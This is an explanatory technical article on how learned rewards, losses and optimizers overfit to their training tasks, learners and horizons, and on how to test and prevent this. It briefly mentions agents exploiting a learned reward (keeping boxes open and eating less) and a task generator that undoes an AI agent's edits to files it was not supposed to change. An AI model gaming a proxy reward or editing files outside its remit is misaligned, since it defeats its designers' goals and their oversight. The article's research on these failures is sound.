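# Preventing learned rewards and losses from overfitting to the conditions they were trained in

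## What a learned objective is and how it overfits

Machine-learning systems improve by adjusting their parameters to raise or lower a number. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the number is a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, the number is the reward the agent collects. People usually write the loss or reward function by hand. A learned objective is a reward function, a loss function or an update rule (a formula that turns experience directly into a change of parameters) whose own parameters come from an outer optimisation process.

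Researchers want such objectives because the goal itself often provides too little feedback to learn from. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward only for winning, which makes feedback very sparse. A bonus for capturing the opponent's queen might help the program learn, even though capturing the queen is not the designer's goal. An automatic search can try many such bonuses and keep the ones that produce strong players.

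However, the search has to test its candidates on certain tasks, with a certain kind of learner, for a certain amount of training. An objective can come to depend on those conditions, so that its good results during the search do not carry over to new tasks, learners or training lengths. This failure is called meta-overfitting.

### Two nested loops

The model or agent that trains on the objective is the inner learner, and its whole training run, from initialisation to last update, is its lifetime. In the inner loop, the learner repeatedly moves its parameters θ a small step in the direction that lowers the objective *f*:

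$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta f_\eta(\theta_k)$$

Here α is the step size and η stands for the parameters of the objective itself. (With a reward in place of a loss, the learner climbs and the minus becomes a plus.) The outer loop, or meta-training, scores the resulting learner on the designer's measure, such as test accuracy or the score in a game, and changes η so that later learners score higher. Then a fresh learner starts from random parameters and the cycle repeats. As a single formula, the outer problem is

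$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}_{T,\,L,\,H}\left[\, M_T\big(\theta_H(\eta; T, L)\big) \right]$$

*T* is a task. *L* is an inner learner, including its architecture, learning algorithm and random starting point. *H* is the training horizon, the number of inner updates before the outer loop evaluates the result. θ_H is the learner after those updates, and *M_T* is the designer's measure on that task. Meta-training samples tasks, learners and horizons from the meta-training distribution. A method that always uses one architecture and one training length still fits the formula, but two of the three sources of variation then have only one value each.

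The learned loss of Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, a method known as ML3, is a good case to follow step by step. A small neural network takes the correct answer and the model's prediction as inputs and outputs a loss value. The model takes one gradient step on that value. An ordinary loss, such as the mean squared error, then scores the updated model. Because the updated parameters depend on η, the chain rule gives the direction in which to change η:

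$$\nabla_\eta M = \nabla_\theta M(\theta_{\text{new}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{\text{new}}}{\partial \eta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta_{\text{new}}}{\partial \eta} = -\alpha \, \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta} \nabla_\theta f_\eta(\theta)$$

After meta-training, the learned loss replaces the ordinary loss for training new models. Bechtle and colleagues meta-trained on a single sine-fitting task, and the resulting loss beat the squared error on ten new sine tasks. On simulated control tasks, their learned loss reached 80% of task performance with, on average, a fifth of the samples needed by PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm. But when the task was to predict the forces that move a simulated two-link arm, the basic version of the learned loss did worst of the three losses they compared.

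A learned reward works the same way. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a recurrent network, which retains information over time, to compute a reward from the agent's history over its lifetime so far. The agent trains only on this reward, while the outer loop adjusts the network to increase the task's own reward, totalled over the whole lifetime. In Empty Rooms, one of their test worlds, a hidden goal stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. The learned reward came to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for returning there. New agents learned more efficiently with this reward than with the task's own reward or a hand-designed bonus for rarely visited states.

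A learned update rule goes further and produces the parameter change itself. *VeLO* (2022) describes a learned optimizer of this type, which replaces hand-designed methods such as Adam for training neural networks. For much of its meta-training, the inner runs lasted 200 to 20,000 steps. Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL are learned update rules for reinforcement-learning agents.

### The optimal reward problem

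The idea that designers should search for a reward rather than give the agent their own goes back to work on animal motivation. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) put the question in evolutionary terms. Evolution favors animals that leave more offspring, but animals also find play and exploration rewarding. The optimal reward problem formalizes this as finding, from a set of candidate rewards, the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest score on the designer's measure (or, for an animal, the highest fitness). The best reward need not resemble that measure.

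Singh, Lewis and colleagues tried this a year later in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with two boxes that could contain food. Fitness was the amount of food the agent ate. They evaluated 54,000 reward functions by simulating whole lifetimes, and the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. The reward for opening boxes helped most clearly when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, because the agent had already learned to open them by the time food appeared.

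Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the best reward can differ from the designer's own because the agent is limited. In their foraging world, an agent could plan up to a fixed number of moves ahead, and they tuned a separate reward for each planning depth. Tuning helped most at intermediate depths. At eight or more moves, the agent could always plan a path to food, and the designer's reward was as good as any. In a second experiment, the agent could see the food, a worm, only when standing on the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate roughly one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than an agent moving at random. A tuned reward, which mostly favored actions the agent had not taken recently, raised this to about one worm every 13 steps. An agent able to keep track of where the worm might be ate one every nine steps.

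These numbers are strong evidence for learned objectives, but the tuned reward can overfit because it corrected for one agent's limitation in one environment. Sorg notes that an optimal reward can never do worse than the designer's reward if the designer's reward is among the candidates. This is true by definition, but only for the agent, environment and measure that define the search. Later methods addressed the same problem without brute-force search. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used gradients to adjust the reward while the agent was running, and Zheng and colleagues extended the gradient approach to neural networks and many lifetimes.

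### Three things an objective can overfit to

The outer formula averages over tasks, learners and horizons, and a learned objective can become too dependent on any of them.

Overfitting to the training tasks is the most familiar kind. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward stops encouraging exploration once the agent finds a goal, because every training world contained exactly one goal. In a world with a second, richer goal, the same reward would probably keep the agent from ever finding it.

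Sorg's thesis illustrates the other two kinds with a grid world called Fish-or-Bait. The agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or learn to carry a worm to a pond without eating it and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Eating worms is easy, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

A learned reward can overfit to the horizon, which is the length of the agent's lifetime. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward leads the agent to eat worms, and for part of that range it heavily penalises fish. At 26,000 steps, the best reward leads the agent to fish. An agent that keeps the 25,000-step reward in a longer life keeps collecting worms worth 0.04 each.

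A learned reward can overfit to the inner learner and fail with a different learner in the same environment. Sorg varied how often the agent takes a random action. The more often it did, the longer its lifetime had to be before the best reward switched from favoring worms to favoring fish. A reward chosen for an agent that rarely acts randomly can therefore lead one that does so more often to pursue fish it doesn't have time to learn to catch.

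These are toy worlds, and Sorg chose each reward by near-exhaustive search, so the results show that the best objective can depend on such details, but not how large the effect is in practice. There is also evidence from ordinary neural networks that the horizon matters. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) used an outer loop with a 100-step horizon to set learning rates, and the resulting values were too small by multiple orders of magnitude. A learning rate is much simpler than a learned loss, but both can be optimized with the same kind of outer loop, and full training runs are usually too long to evaluate in that loop.

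Dependence on the inner learner seems easier to avoid, at least between similar learners. Zheng and colleagues trained their reward with actor-critic agents, and it still worked for Q-learning agents. Bechtle and colleagues meta-trained their loss on two-layer networks, and performance varied only mildly when they reused it on networks of other depths. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, went further and shared one objective among a population of agents during meta-training.

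### How this differs from ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, the inner learner fits chance patterns in its own training data within a single lifetime, then does badly on new data from the same task. Meta-overfitting happens in η. For learning across tasks, *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) describes the smallest unit of training as changing from the sample to the task.

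Suppose someone meta-trains a loss on five image-recognition tasks with 100,000 pictures each. The outer loop has only five examples, because each task counts as one. The loss may therefore fail on a sixth task even if every inner learner passes the usual check of doing well on new pictures from its own task. Conversely, a large model can memorise a tiny dataset even when its objective is sound. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) makes the general point that an extra level of learning adds another place to overfit, and reports overfitting at both levels in common benchmarks.

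It helps to separate two gaps. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the empirical objective, which meta-training actually maximises, from the population objective, and treats generalization outside the training distribution as a further matter. Write Ĵ for the average score over the sampled tasks, learners and horizons, *J* for the expected score over the whole distribution behind them, and *J*_new for the expected score under the conditions of actual use. Then

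$$\hat{J} - J_{\text{new}} = (\hat{J} - J) + (J - J_{\text{new}})$$

Drawing more samples from the same distribution shrinks the first bracket but may not shrink the second, which depends on how far the conditions of use are from anything meta-training could have sampled. A single average score hides both, so *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports returns on the meta-training tasks separately from those on environments outside them.

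The two scores can differ sharply. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent matched a strong baseline on 45 robot-manipulation tasks used in training but failed to generalize to five tasks held out for the final test. Meta-training produced an agent there, not an objective, so the result is only an analogy for how learned objectives overfit.

### Goodhart's law

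Meta-overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Selecting strongly for high scores on a measure weakens the measure's link to the goal it stood for. The measure may track the goal well across ordinary cases, but a disproportionate number of the highest-scoring cases score well for some other reason, and a strong search finds them.

With a learned objective, this can happen in two places. The outer loop selects η by its score on the meta-training distribution, which is a proxy for performance in general. With tens of thousands of candidates and noisy estimates, part of the winner's lead will tend to come from luck, or from features that only the training conditions share. Meanwhile, the inner learner optimises *f*, which is a proxy for the designer's measure. In the box experiment, an agent has to open a box in order to eat, so it is reasonable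 to reward opening boxes. But under some of the rewards that Singh and colleagues tried, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than under the best reward, and ate less because they did not stop to take the food. This is an exploit, a way of scoring well without producing the result the designer wanted. The outer loop discarded these rewards because it counted food, but it could not have done so if the exploit had appeared only in worlds it never sampled.

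The main defenses each act on a different part of this set-up:

| Defense | What it changes | Overfitting it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | The tasks on which inner learners train | To the tasks |
| Varied learners | Architectures, learning algorithms and settings of the inner learners | To the inner learner |
| Varied horizons | The number of updates before the outer loop judges the objective | To the horizon |
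| Restricted form | The inputs and complexity of the objective | To the tasks and the inner learner |
| Penalties | The score, which drops for sharp, overconfident or memorised objectives | Mainly to the tasks |

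## Testing a learned objective on tasks, learners and training lengths it has not seen

A learned objective can overfit to its training tasks, the inner learner or the training length, so a test has to vary all three. The tester first freezes the objective's parameters η and must not change them after that. The tester then uses the objective to train new learners from random starting points, and scores them on the designer's measure. Agents left over from meta-training can't be used instead, because they learned partly from earlier versions of the objective.

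The tester first repeats the conditions of meta-training, then changes one factor at a time, and finally changes everything together:

| Test | Task | Inner learner | Horizon | A lower score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | *T* | *L* | *H* | – |
| New task | *T′* | *L* | *H* | the task gap |
| New learner | *T* | *L′* | *H* | the learner gap |
| Longer training | *T* | *L* | *H′* | the horizon gap |
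| All new | *T′* | *L′* | *H′* | the combined gap |

Subtracting raw scores does not work across tasks, because a return of 250 is excellent in one environment and close to nothing in another. One solution is to place each score between two fixed points, both measured under the same conditions:

$$A(T,L,H) = \frac{M_\eta - M_0}{M_{\text{ref}} - M_0}$$

*M*_η is the average score of learners trained on the frozen objective. *M*₀ is the average with the same objective before meta-training, when its parameters are random, and *M*_ref is the average with a tuned hand-designed algorithm. A value of 0 means meta-training added nothing, and a value of 1 means the learned objective matches the hand-designed algorithm. The task gap is *A*(*T*, *L*, *H*) − *A*(*T′*, *L*, *H*), and the other gaps follow the same pattern. If *M*_ref and *M*₀ are nearly equal, the fraction becomes unstable and reporting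 the raw scores is safer.

The gap from changing the task, learner and training length together need not equal the sum of the gaps from changing each one alone. For example, in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a reward that favors fish can become harmful when the agent acts more randomly, and a longer lifetime can undo that harm.

Published tests often change several factors at once. *Celo2* (2026) meta-trains a learned optimizer on small image tasks, then uses it to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a task 30,000 times larger, for 25 times as many steps. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) goes from 160 steps in meta-training to 100,000 steps on language tasks that meta-training did not include. Both papers report success, which is stronger evidence when several factors change than when only one does. But if either optimizer had failed,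 the test could not have shown whether the task, the model or the training length was responsible.

*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) reports generally poor transfer between two "tasks" that differ in both data and network. One is a simple fully connected network that classifies pictures of clothing, and the other is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The result therefore combines a task gap with a learner gap, which is harder to notice because the word "task" covers both. Testing the two missing combinations of data and network would separate the gaps.

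### What to compare with

Training new agents with an untrained objective shows how much of the result comes from meta-training, because agents may improve anyway if the task is easy or if other parts of the agent learn by ordinary rules. Kirsch and colleagues come close to this comparison by testing their objective at five stages of meta-training, each time on three new agents in an unseen environment. The agents improved only marginally after 28,000 steps of meta-training, but made consistent progress after 86,000, though with large differences between runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from meta-training.

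Comparing a learned objective with a tuned hand-designed algorithm shows whether the learned objective is worth using, but the result depends on which algorithm the tester picks. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), the best learned optimizer beat a well-tuned AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer, on every task tested. But on language modelling, Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, reached a lower validation loss than the learned optimizer.

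The comparison also depends on where the hand-designed algorithm is tuned, because settings such as its learning rate can overfit too. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* simulated tuning the optimizer NAdamW on the clothing task and found that better settings carried over to two of four other tasks, while the remaining two showed signs of meta-overfitting. Tuning the hand-designed algorithm on the meta-training tasks and carrying the settings over shows which method transfers better, while tuning it directly on the new task shows what a practitioner would gain or lose by switching, so both comparisons are useful. The best settings also change with the length of training, so a fair test across training lengths has to retune the hand-designed algorithm for each one.

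Tuning on the test environments can favor the learned objective. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a language model proposed algorithms, and the researchers tuned each algorithm's settings separately for every environment, including the test environments. The paper acknowledges that this tuning relies on samples from the test environments, so those environments were not strictly unseen.

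Finally, optimizers given the same number of updates may not use the same amount of computation, because a learned optimizer does extra work at every step. On the clothing task, the learned optimizer in *Practical tradeoffs* was faster than NAdamW in steps but slower in wall-clock time.

### A test that exposed overfitting

Kirsch and colleagues compared their method, MetaGenRL, with RL², which trains a recurrent network across environments. In a new environment, the network adapts by updating its memory while its weights stay fixed, so the same weights encode both its learning rule and its behaviour. MetaGenRL instead learns a separate objective and uses it to train new agents from scratch.

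They meta-trained both on two simulated environments, Lunar (landing a spacecraft) and Cheetah (a running robot). They then tested on those two and on Hopper, a one-legged robot that neither method had seen. The table gives average returns, with two hand-designed algorithms that trained directly on each environment:

| Method | Lunar (seen) | Cheetah (seen) | Hopper (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 258 | 2552 | 2363 |
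| RL² | 283 | 2218 | 5 |
| PPO | 187 | 1455 | 1894 |
| DDPG with TD3 improvements | 288 | 8315 | 2718 |

On Lunar, RL² beat both MetaGenRL and PPO and nearly matched the best hand-designed algorithm. It also beat PPO on Cheetah. But its return on Hopper was only 5, which would have been hard to predict from the other two scores. If we divide each return by PPO's, treating zero as a rough floor, MetaGenRL goes from 1.38 on Lunar to 1.25 on Hopper, a task gap of 0.13. RL² falls from 1.51 to almost zero.

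The Hopper result needs qualification because RL² did badly there even when it had trained on Hopper, with a return of 289. Kirsch and colleagues also had to pad its inputs with zeros so that one network could handle environments of different sizes, which may have hurt its performance. A cleaner measure of the task gap is to keep the test environment fixed and compare versions that did and did not train on it. On Lunar, RL² scored 283 when it had trained there and −479 when it had trained on Cheetah and Hopper instead, which confirms the overfitting without relying on the Hopper result.

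MetaGenRL does less well on the same check. Its return on Lunar fell from 258 to 18 when Lunar was left out of the training environments, well below PPO's 187. Leaving out Hopper lowered its return there only from 2439 to 2363. Testing on a single held-out environment would have made the method look either very good or rather poor, depending on the environment.

Ranking methods by their scores on the training conditions can also give the wrong order for new conditions. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compared several ways of learning a replacement for part of PPO's loss. The versions proposed by a language model scored worst on the meta-training environments and best on the others, though they benefited from the tuning described above.

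### Two levels of random seeds

A random seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters. Tests of learned objectives involve two kinds of seed. A meta-training seed affects the outer loop, so changing it produces a different objective. A test seed affects only the new learner that trains on a finished objective.

Suppose a tester runs meta-training *R* times and trains *S* fresh learners on each resulting objective. If σ²_meta is the variance between objectives and σ²_test is the variance between learners that share one, the variance of the overall average is

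$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{meta}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{RS}$$

With a single meta-training run, *R* is 1, and training more learners does not shrink the first term. For example, suppose there are twelve test runs and both standard deviations are one point. Six objectives with two learners each, the design that Kirsch and colleagues used, give a standard error of 0.5 points, while one objective with twelve learners gives 1.04. But a tester who calculates the standard error from the spread of the twelve scores from that one objective will report about 0.29, because those scores can't be used to estimate how much results vary between objectives.

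A single meta-training run can show that one objective works, which may be enough for someone who only wants to use that objective. The run provides little evidence about the method that produced it.

Single meta-training runs are still common because meta-training takes so much compute. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* used 16 test seeds but one meta-training seed, and describes this as standard procedure. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reports that meta-training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), which few groups could repeat even once. The optimizer introduced in *Celo* needed 24 GPU hours, which makes repeated runs realistic.

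There is some direct evidence that the meta-training seed matters. *Practical tradeoffs* found high variability during meta-training in both seeds it examined. It also found that transfer seemed to depend more on details of the meta-training process than on the learned optimizer's architecture.

A single training run can be misleading, as related work on language models shows. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards for reinforcement learning, with three training runs for each. For one reward, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, even though the signs differed. These rewards were not meta-learned, but the same statistical problem applies to rewards that are.

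Three runs are better than one but still leave a lot of uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run with three seeds and estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs had agreed by chance. On most tasks, though, using more than five seeds added little precision.

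### How selection inflates scores

Noise does more damage when the tester uses the same scores to choose a winner. Suppose a search produces 120 candidate objectives that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 120 is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the winner's score is too high by

$$2.6 \times 0.05 \approx 0.13$$

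The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and would be about 0.08 for 10 and 0.16 for 1,000. Running four times as many seeds per candidate halves it. Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected inflation for 120 candidates drops from 0.13 to about 0.09.

Settings that score best on a few random seeds can do much worse on new ones. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned settings on one group of seeds and tested the best configurations on five new ones. On Acrobot, a simple control task, the best configurations from one tuning method did more than four times worse on the new seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated each setting's true performance from 250 runs,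 then simulated researchers choosing settings from only a few runs. With ten or fewer seeds, choosing a separate setting for each environment lost several times as much performance as choosing one setting for all of them. Choosing a learned objective by its average across many tasks should likewise be safer, because some of the luck cancels out.

The remedy is to separate choosing from reporting:

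1. Score all candidates cheaply and keep a few finalists.
2. Re-evaluate the finalists on fresh seeds, with more runs each, and choose the winner from these new scores alone.
3. Test the winner once, on held-out tasks, learners and horizons.

The re-evaluation removes most but not all of the inflation, because the tester again picks the highest score. If the original standard error of 0.05 came from three runs per candidate, and three equally good finalists each get ten new runs, the remaining inflation is about 0.02. The number to report therefore comes from the final test. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) re-evaluated six searched rewards this way, and the three with the highest search scores all scored lower than the other three.

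*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) separates its data in a similar way. It searches for kernels, which are functions that a statistical model uses to measure how similar two inputs are. It uses one set of tasks to guide the search and another to choose between candidates, and it holds out six families of problems for testing. The accepted kernels had test errors between 0.601 and 0.676, and the paper concludes that acceptance does not guarantee good transfer.

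Fresh seeds correct only for luck. It takes new conditions to reveal that a candidate exploits some feature of the training tasks.

### Early stopping

Meta-training can also go on for too long. *Practical tradeoffs* meta-trained a learned optimizer on the clothing task and tracked its performance on both that task and the photograph task. The optimizer improved on both at first, and at its best it beat the hand-designed optimizers on both. It then kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on the photograph task. Both meta-training runs shown in the paper followed this pattern.

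Early stopping uses this pattern. At regular intervals, the tester saves a copy of the objective, uses it to train several fresh learners on tasks outside meta-training, and records their scores. When the scores stop improving, the tester ends meta-training and keeps the copy with the best average score.

Fresh learners are essential here too. Kirsch and colleagues found that, on Lunar, the agents in meta-training became good early, so later updates to the objective came mostly from agents with little left to learn. These updates appeared to make the objective worse at training new agents, even on Lunar. The researchers suggest that the objective had "forgotten" the early stages of learning, and propose early stopping or keeping some older agents as solutions, but they tested neither. The existing agents' scores would not have revealed the problem, because those agents were already past the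 stage at which the objective had become less useful.

But choosing when to stop is also a selection. A tester who compares 20 saved copies and keeps the best will overestimate its score, for the same reason as with 120 candidates. The tasks used to choose the stopping point have also influenced the objective, so they no longer count as held-out, and the final test needs different ones.

### How a held-out set wears out

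The same thing can happen slowly to the final test set. Suppose a team tests one new version of its method every week for a year and keeps the version with the best held-out score. Even if all 52 versions are equally good, a standard error of 0.05 would inflate the winning score by about 0.11. New seeds would correct that number, but the team would still have gradually fitted its method to those particular tasks by using the results to make design choices, even though the outer loop never used the tasks.

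*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system that makes some of this overfitting harder. It generates tasks in which an AI agent has to write part of a learning algorithm, such as a loss function. The agent can experiment on known datasets, but DiscoGen creates the code for the hidden test datasets only after the agent has finished. It also undoes any changes to files the agent was not supposed to edit. When agents failed, the cause was often a syntax error or code that fitted only the known datasets, for example because it assumed a fixed input size.

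Testing on hidden datasets changed the conclusions of one experiment. Goldie and colleagues had a language model improve an agent's instructions using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, to compare the results. The instructions from five tasks scored slightly higher than those from thirty on the datasets that agents could experiment with (1063 against 1047), but clearly lower on the hidden datasets (978 against 1067).

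A hidden test set loses value once published, because later agents' training data may include it. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they do not name publicly. Teams without a private test set can count how often they consult a held-out set, specify the final comparison in advance, and replace the set when it has influenced too many decisions.

A fresh test set still covers only the changes that someone thought to include. Metoyer's selected reward did well on its held-out task, but learning collapsed when Metoyer added a reset action that was absent during the search.

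## Choosing how many training tasks to use, and which

Held-out tests can reveal that an objective has overfitted to its training tasks, but they don't prevent it. The most direct way to prevent it is to meta-train on more varied tasks, so that an objective that relies on a peculiarity of one task scores worse on the others.

### Why variety helps

Suppose a learned reward includes a bonus for moving left, because the food in one training task always lies to the left. The bonus raises the score on that task by *b* and lowers it on each of the other *n* − 1 tasks by *c*. Its effect on the average score is

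$$\frac{b - (n-1)\,c}{n}$$

The bonus improves the outer loop's objective only while the number of training tasks, *n*, is smaller than 1 + *b*/*c*, where *b* is the number of points the bonus gains on one task and *c* is the number it loses on each of the others. If it gains ten points on one task and loses one point on each of the others, it raises the total score with up to ten training tasks and lowers it with twelve or more.

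Adding tasks does not remove every peculiarity, though. If the bonus does no harm elsewhere, *c* is zero and the bonus still adds *b*/*n* to the average, so extra tasks weaken the incentive without reversing it. Adding tasks helps even less when many of them have the same peculiarity. If a share *p* of the tasks that meta-training could draw have food on the left, the expected effect is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which does not depend on *n*. In Empty Rooms, every world had exactly one goal, so *p* was 1 and adding more rooms would not have pushed the learned reward to keep agents exploring.

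### Number, range and relevance

At least three properties of a set of training tasks matter: the number of distinct tasks, their range (how much they differ) and their relevance (how closely the problems they pose match those of the target tasks). In reinforcement learning, these problems include exploration (finding a reward at all), delayed credit (working out which earlier action earned a later reward) and randomness (the same action leading to different outcomes).

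A large set of tasks can still lack variety. DiscoGen, a task generator from Goldie and colleagues, can produce about 99 billion tasks from 14 domains of machine learning, but 98% of them belong to a single domain, in which several reinforcement-learning agents learn together. This is because each new dataset nearly triples the number of possible tasks in its domain. Training on uniformly drawn tasks would mean training almost entirely on that domain, so Goldie and colleagues recommend balancing the draws across domains.

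Training tasks can also vary in more than one way. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses a small grid world called ColorGrid, in which an agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. Rearranging the grid changes where the agent's moves lead, and even a 3 × 3 grid has 362,880 arrangements. Adding either more arrangements or more reward functions improved generalization, but only a diverse mixture of both closed the gap between training and test scores.

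Performance on new tasks can depend more on how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks than on diversity alone. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found this by comparing uniform sampling of training tasks with sampling that represented groups of dissimilar tasks equally. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes from theory that extra tasks may not help unless the number of relevant tasks grows in proportion.

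None of these last three results comes from learned objectives, but the same should hold for learned objectives, because drawing more samples from a distribution does not bring it any closer to the conditions of use.

### From toy worlds to Atari

Training tasks can be much simpler than the target task and still be relevant to it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) meta-trained an update rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) on toy worlds and then used it to train agents on Atari games.

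An LPG agent outputs its action probabilities π and a vector *y* of 30 numbers that have no fixed meaning. The update rule is a recurrent network that processes the agent's recent experience backwards in time. For each step it outputs π̂, which determines how much to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action, and ŷ, a target for the agent's vector. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

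$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\right]$$

where *D*_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and α_y sets the weight of the second term. The network receives rewards, probabilities and predictions but no observations, so the same rule can train agents in worlds with completely different inputs.

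The main training set had 15 environments, five from each of three kinds of toy world:

- In tabular grid worlds, the agent collects objects worth 1 or −1, whose locations stay the same for a whole lifetime.
- In random grid worlds, the objects are in new places in every episode.
- In delayed chains, the agent's first action determines whether it receives 1 or −1 at the end of the episode, up to 50 steps later. Some variants add random rewards along the way.

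Agents trained with LPG outperformed humans on 14 of the 57 Atari games. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the toy environments but did worse than A2C on Atari as a whole. Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and its settings by their results on two of the Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so the transfer was not purely from toy worlds.

Oh and colleagues compared three sets of training environments to see what made the transfer work. The number of Atari games with above-human scores rose quickly as the number of environments grew, and certain kinds of environment, such as delayed chains, helped significantly. The researchers suggested that a small but carefully designed set might be enough to produce a general rule.

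Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, objected that the three sets differed in both the number and the kind of tasks. If someone adds five delayed chains to a set of grid worlds and the score rises, part of the gain may come from having five more tasks of any kind, and the rest from the chains in particular:

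$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{number}} + \Delta_{\text{kind}}$$

A single measurement can't separate the effect of the number of training tasks from the effect of their kind. Adding five more grid worlds instead would measure the effect of number, and replacing five grid worlds with chains would measure the effect of kind.

Different kinds of task can also require opposite changes to the update rule. For example, the best π̂ is smaller in environments where the agent's learning rate is relatively large. If the rule's inputs don't distinguish these environments from others, the outer loop makes contradictory corrections to it. Oh and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the learning rate and α_y separately for each environment during meta-training, favoring values that had led to high returns there. Meta-training tended to be very unstable when they fixed these settings instead,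 or when they removed the penalties from their outer objective. For an unseen environment, someone has to choose the agent's settings by hand, as with an ordinary algorithm.

### Drawing tasks at random

Domain randomisation, in which a program draws each task's parameters at random from a fixed range, is the simplest way to produce many tasks. It also lets researchers change the number of tasks without systematically changing the kinds of task, because every task comes from the same distribution. Jackson and colleagues generalised LPG's grid worlds so that the grid size, walls, starting position, episode length and object properties could all vary. They drew task sets of different sizes from this single distribution, meta-trained LPG on each set, and tested the resulting rules on MinAtar, a simplified version of some Atari games.

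Performance rose with the number of training levels. The correlation was statistically significant for the total score and three of the four games, and weakly positive for the fourth. This is the clearest evidence here that the number of training tasks matters in its own right, at least for one update rule and one family of tasks. However, Kirsch and colleagues saw no benefit from adding environments with MetaGenRL.

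*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) also reports that more training environments lead to better algorithms. It compares, for example, a search that used only CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, with one that also used a lunar-landing task. The scores in that comparison are returns on the training environments, so they don't measure whether the algorithms transfer better.

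Interesting structure may be rare in randomly drawn tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that domain randomisation often produces tasks that are trivial, impossible or irrelevant to the target. In their grid worlds, maze-like walls make exploration hard because they make the shortest path to an object unusually long, but uniform sampling seldom produces such walls. If one level in a hundred were a maze, a random set of 64 levels would have a 53% chance of containing no maze. In a set with exactly one maze, that maze would get only 1/64 of the weight in the average score. This may help explain why Jackson and colleagues found that five handcrafted levels worked better than 64 random ones.

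### Training on real games

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh and colleagues (2025) used existing video games instead of toy worlds to discover their update rules, called DiscoRL. As in LPG, the agent makes predictions that have no fixed meaning, and a meta-network produces the targets for them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third party's summary of the paper, describes a simplified form of the agent's loss. The loss adds up the distances between the meta-network's targets and three of the agent's outputs: its policy, its predictions from the current observation, and its predictions for each possible action. Another term trains two outputs that have conventional meanings, an estimate of each action's value and an extra prediction of the agent's policy.

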